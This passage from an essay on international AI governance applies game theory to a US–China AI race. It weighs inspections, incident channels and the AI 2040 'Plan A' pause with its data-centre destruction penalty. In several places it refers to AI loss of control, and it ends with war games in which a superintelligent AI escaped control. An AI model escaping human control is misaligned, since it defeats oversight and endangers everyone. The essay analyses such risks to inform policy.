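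Words probably influence which prize governments pursue more than whether they compete. It is hard to be more definite because the speeches came with export controls and heavy spending, which would have alarmed a rival on their own.

### Payoffs that nobody has measured

The most serious weakness of these models is that their authors choose the payoffs. Four payoffs can be ranked in 24 ways, and small changes to the assumptions can produce any of the main games. In the RAND example, keep A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.3, and change only the danger:

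| Danger if one state races | Danger if both race | Game |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | Deadlock |
| 1 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 3 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 3 | Chicken |
| 3 | 5 | Harmony |

Nobody has measured these dangers, so modellers can choose values for them that produce the game they want. A model that produces a prisoner's dilemma is therefore not evidence that governments are in one.

More elaborate models have the same problem, though it may be harder to see. Gan sets the strength of the contest between laboratories so that they devote half of their computing power to capability research, as they do in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model can't be evidence that real laboratories would race that fast. Gan acknowledges this, and how much the results depend on the method. The contest accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common pace if he removes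 it first, but only 39% if he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it adds.

Gan also assumes that safety researchers keep learning during a delay, which is why delay helps in his model. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and the laboratories would not slow down even under a common rule. People may therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about whether safety researchers would use the time well.

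The models are most useful for finding such premises. The claim that the United States must race because China will holds only if P is greater than S and China's choice does not depend on what the United States does. The first condition fails if a second racer adds enough danger. The claim that no treaty could hold is true only if a government prefers the race to every available limit, including a partial one, or if nobody could detect a breakout in time. Anyone who expects fear alone to stop the race has to explain why a frightened government would hold back before it trusted its rival to do the same.

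## Which institutions suit which game?

A frightened government might hold back if it had inspectors in its rival's data centres, a direct line to the rival's leaders, or a settled rule for both to follow. Which of these would be enough depends on the game. In a 1982 article reprinted in *Why Nations Cooperate*, Stein (1990) considers when self-interested states would give up deciding everything for themselves. He identifies two kinds of problem, which need different institutions.

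In a collaboration problem, states that decide independently end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than one they could reach together, but the better outcome is unstable because each state gains by cheating. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. An agreement therefore has to define cheating, and each party must be able to detect it immediately. The American-Soviet strategic arms treaties worked this way, and so did the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up the coffee market and had an elaborate system for monitoring compliance.

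In a coordination problem, several outcomes are stable, and states mainly want to avoid a bad one. For example, pilots and air traffic controllers may speak any language they share, but international rules require control centres to have enough English speakers on duty to direct foreign pilots. Once such a rule exists, a party that breaks it hurts itself, so nobody has to police it.

States cheat on collaboration agreements secretly, because they benefit only while the others comply. They break coordination agreements openly, accepting some loss to push the others towards a rule they like better. So how a government breaks a rule is a clue to which game it thinks it is in.

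Duncan Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) criticizes the habit of treating every failure to cooperate as a prisoner's dilemma, and shows that coordination problems can have very different properties. In *Interests, power, and multilateralism* (1992), Martin expects multilateral institutions to solve coordination problems efficiently, but not collaboration problems. This favours a broad forum for AI testing standards, and a small agreement with strict inspections for a halt to AI development. She also expects powerful states to choose whichever workable institutions serve their own interests.

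### Matching the institution to the game

A prisoner's dilemma requires monitoring and penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from racing. In the RAND example with *c* = 1, a state gains 0.6 by racing against a restrained rival. If inspectors have an even chance of detecting the racing, but only after it is too late for the rival to catch up, the penalty must exceed 1.2 to deter it. Officials who mistook the game for a stag hunt would rely on summits and assurances. Both governments would make convincing promises while racing at undeclared sites, and the failure might stay hidden until one of them had a decisive lead.

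Stein thinks a stag hunt needs hardly any institution, because both sides want the same outcome and will reach it once each knows the other's preferences. At most, they need a treaty that provides assurance. In the 19th century, for example, some states returned fugitives on an informal promise of reciprocity, while others wanted a treaty first. This view is too optimistic for AI, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium and governments can't see each other's estimates of the danger. They need information about each other's projects, a shared assessment of the danger, and ways to reassure each other. If they misread a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma, each might demand intrusive inspections that the other could not accept, and treat the refusal as proof of bad faith. The talks would then collapse even though both sides wanted to stop racing.

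Chicken counts as a coordination problem in Stein's scheme, since the drivers share only a wish not to crash. A rule can settle who gives way by who the drivers are (Cadillacs go before Volkswagens) or by the situation (the driver on the right goes first). In the earlier example of chicken, taking turns would give each state an average of 5, which is better than the 4.44 from choosing at random but worse than the 6 from mutual restraint. Taking turns is also useless if the first race decides everything. Mutual restraint would need policing, because each state would rather race against a restrained rival.

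Two states in a game of chicken most urgently need crisis communication and clear limits, so that neither provokes a response it did not expect. If one state mistakes the game for a stag hunt, its assurances of restraint will encourage the other to race. Mistaking a stag hunt for chicken is just as harmful, because a government that tries to frighten a willing partner into yielding may convince it that restraint is hopeless.

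When two states want a common rule but disagree about which one, they need a forum that both accept and something to trade. Side payments can compensate the state that gives up its preferred rule, and once the rule is agreed, neither has much reason to break it. Negotiators who mistake this situation for a prisoner's dilemma might spend years designing inspections for a testing standard that nobody would secretly break, without settling whose standard to use. If they mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a coordination problem, they would agree on a limit without inspections, even though each state could gain by secretly exceeding it.

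No institution can produce restraint in a deadlock. Stein points out that a party satisfied with the present outcome has no reason to give up deciding for itself. New evidence of danger or a better offer might change its payoffs. Until then, negotiators who mistook the deadlock for a prisoner's dilemma would solve one verification problem after another, and the reluctant government would raise a new one each time.

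The leader and the follower may also need different things from the same agreement. In one example based on Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader was in a stag hunt and the follower in a prisoner's dilemma. Stein notes that in such cases only the party with a dominant strategy has to be restrained, while the other needs assurance that it has been. The agreement would therefore mainly restrict the follower, which would probably want something in return.

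### What the existing AI arrangements are for

Most of the arrangements that governments have made so far suit coordination problems, stag hunts or crises:

| Arrangement | Position in late 2026 | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September, but with no public definition of an incident by mid-November | Accidents and misunderstandings, as in chicken |
| Scientific assessments | A UN panel, and a second International AI Safety Report in February | Different estimates of the danger, as in a stag hunt |
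| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Founded in 2024 by ten members, not including China, and renamed in 2025 to stress measurement and evaluation | Choosing common methods, and sharing evidence of danger |
| Shared testing standards | Britain plans to publish details before the G20 meets in Miami in December | Choosing one rule among several |
| Limits on superintelligence | Proposals only | The temptation to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma |

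The incident channel only partly fits its purpose. In a crisis, both governments want their messages to get through, so neither has a reason to misuse the channel. But a government whose own AI had caused an embarrassing accident might prefer to hide it, and a telephone line would not prevent that.

Scientific assessments can also help with verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. But an assessment removes the temptation to race only if it raises both governments' estimates of the danger far enough (above 1.6 in the RAND example).

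The proposed limits on superintelligence are the only item in the table that addresses a prisoner's dilemma directly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how they were used. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues believe these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist, which is the obstacle that matters if the game is a deadlock.

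### Plan A

The most detailed proposal combines institutions for several games. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) dates to July 9, 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing power, the whole world stops training new models, and, after long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules.

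Each part suits a different problem:

| Part of Plan A | How it works | Game it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Declared compute | Chips go to data centres that the rival's auditors can inspect | Prisoner's dilemma, though it would also reassure a stag hunter |
| Verified pause | Data centres may run existing models but not train new ones | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Open research | Companies publish their training methods but not the models themselves | Stag hunt |
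| Restart under a ceiling | Both countries raise the permitted level of capability together | Coordination with distributional conflict |
| Compute destruction | If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since it began | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Shared benefits | Other countries get data centres, access to AI and some of the income | Coordination, as a side payment |

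Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that auditors would follow new chips from the factory and trace old ones through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that auditors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. The equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare.

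The 98.5% may be optimistic, because Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that nearly 5% of frontier chips would remain unaccounted for. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's own members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explains that if the Chinese government doesn't know where smuggled chips are, it can't fully account for them, and its honest declaration will look like a lie.

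Open research is the part best suited to a stag hunt. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that it would let everyone learn which practices are frightening and stop them. Open research also narrows the United States' lead over China, because China can use whatever the United States publishes. This gives China a reason to join and the United States a reason to hesitate.

### Would anyone carry out the penalty?

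Under Plan A's unusual penalty, if one side broke the agreement, the other could destroy its data centres, but would expect to lose its own in return. To make this possible, new Chinese data centres would be built in Canada, within reach of American forces, and new American ones in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces. The chips would also need regular coded permission from the rival to keep running.

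Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a government probably wouldn't do this. Suppose the United States starts racing. If China destroys the American data centres, it loses its own. Otherwise, both countries keep their data centres and the race resumes. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from striking, which is what both want, but here the same fear would protect the country that broke the agreement.

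Suppose China counts a disaster, whether defeat or loss of control, as a loss of 100, and losing its data centres as a loss of 25. If destroying the American sites would cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 20%, it is worth 30, which is more than the 25 China would lose, so China should do it. If it would cut the risk only from 40% to 20%, it is worth 20, and China should hold back. American leaders can make the same calculation, so the penalty deters them only if they think China is frightened enough to impose it. The penalty is therefore least reliable in a prisoner's dilemma between governments that see only a modest danger, even though the agreement depends on it most there.

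China would have to fear mainly losing control of AI, because carrying out the penalty would leave it further behind in the race. On Plan A's figures for 2040, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States before the destruction and only a tenth as much afterwards. The victim's loss from carrying out the penalty also grows over time. A violator could soon rebuild its data centres, so the victim would have to destroy chip factories and robot industries as well, and would lose its own. If that raised China's loss from 25 to 60, the penalty would have to cut the risk of disaster by more than 60 percentage points to be worth carrying out.

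Meanwhile the danger from a breakout grows. Plan A holds back software while computing power increases about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. By Gan's formula, a response window 25 times shorter requires a detection rate 25 times higher.

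Forethought leans towards freezing hardware and letting software advance slowly, mainly because governments could later switch to Plan A more easily than they could destroy data centres they had already built. But software spreads more easily to secret projects, and larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

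The penalty could also create the game of chicken that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* warns that data centres deliberately left vulnerable would invite seizure, pre-emptive attack, or destruction in a false alarm. As with MAIM, a state that waited might lose its chance to act. The evidence would also be less clear than in a nuclear crisis. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments would learn of a dangerous AI project from experts who notoriously disagree.

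### Half of a deal

The same critique identifies a coordination gap in Plan A, which has elaborate procedures for detecting and punishing violations but none for deciding what counts as one. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve of the work, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

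A co-author of the plan replied that even this arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited suggestions for a better one. That may be true, but a government has more to fear from an unclear rule when the penalty is the destruction of much of its economy. One side could see a new method as a violation while the other saw it as ordinary research. The two countries could agree in advance to ban new methods until both approve them. This would settle such disputes, but it would favour the more cautious government, and either country could veto a method because it mainly helped its rival.

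Plan A would also need two willing governments. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that time is on their side and don't take loss of control very seriously, in which case they won't want a deal yet. He expects them to change their minds if they conclude that they can't catch up. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to end up wanting an agreement, because it is ahead. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%.

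### Should governments design for the worst game?

No institutional design can overcome deadlock, the worst game, so the practical question is whether to prepare for a prisoner's dilemma. Consider a government with stag hunt payoffs (*c* = 3) that isn't sure whether its rival has the same payoffs or those of a prisoner's dilemma (*c* = 1). It can rely on reassurance, which subtracts nothing from payoffs, or on inspections, which subtract 0.5 from each side's payoff and have a 50% chance of catching a breakout in time.

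Inspections this good deter both kinds of rival, so the government gets 6 − 0.5, or 5.5, either way. If it holds back relying on reassurance alone, it gets 6 if the rival is like itself and 1.4 if the rival races. Inspections are therefore the better choice if the government thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma. Few governments could be 89% sure that a rival isn't, which is a good argument for designing strict institutions.

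The argument fails if strictness reduces the payoff from an agreement too much. If inspections reduce each side's payoff by 1.2, a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would get 4.8 from the agreement and 5 from mutual racing, so it would refuse to sign. Inspections can expose secrets as well as cost money, and an agreement that has to wait for new equipment may come too late.

A design that assumes distrust may also encourage it. Since publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo has come to think it concedes too much by assuming that neither the United States nor China will regulate AI unless the other does, when many Americans already want regulation regardless of what other countries do. He would now have the United States regulate its own companies first, and seek a verified deal if China then raced ahead. He argues that this would also slow China because much of its progress builds on American work. Regulating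 first would be the kind of trial of restraint Kydd recommends, and it would suit a stag hunt well. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would give up part of its lead before it had any agreement, so the trial would have to be small enough for it to absorb the loss.

### Can a modest agreement change the next game?

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that research and policy today can make later agreements possible by reducing the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises. In the last example, a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would reject the agreement if inspections cost 1.2 but sign it if they cost 0.5. The two governments could cooperate on this research before deciding whether they want a halt. Harack expects verification to remain infeasible for some subjects, especially detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

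IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre and fund research on verification. It also recommends extending the American lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. This combination makes sense for a government that doesn't know which game it is in, because the data centre would be useful if China wanted an agreement and the lead would be useful if it didn't. However, the controls may make China less willing to believe that the data centre is a sincere offer.

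Other modest steps affect different payoffs. Joint tests could persuade an unworried government that the danger is real. Practice with the incident channel could reduce false alarms, which would lower how much detection an agreement needs. But a good record of compliance with such shallow agreements would be weak evidence that a government would comply with a halt.

A poorly designed first step could make the next game worse. An agreement that lets computing power accumulate raises the payoff from breaking it later, and a standard that only one bloc helped to write gives the other a reason to build its own. Waiting has dangers too. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games, and in quite a few of them the United States and China agreed to shut down AI development, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped control, when it was too late for inspectors to help.
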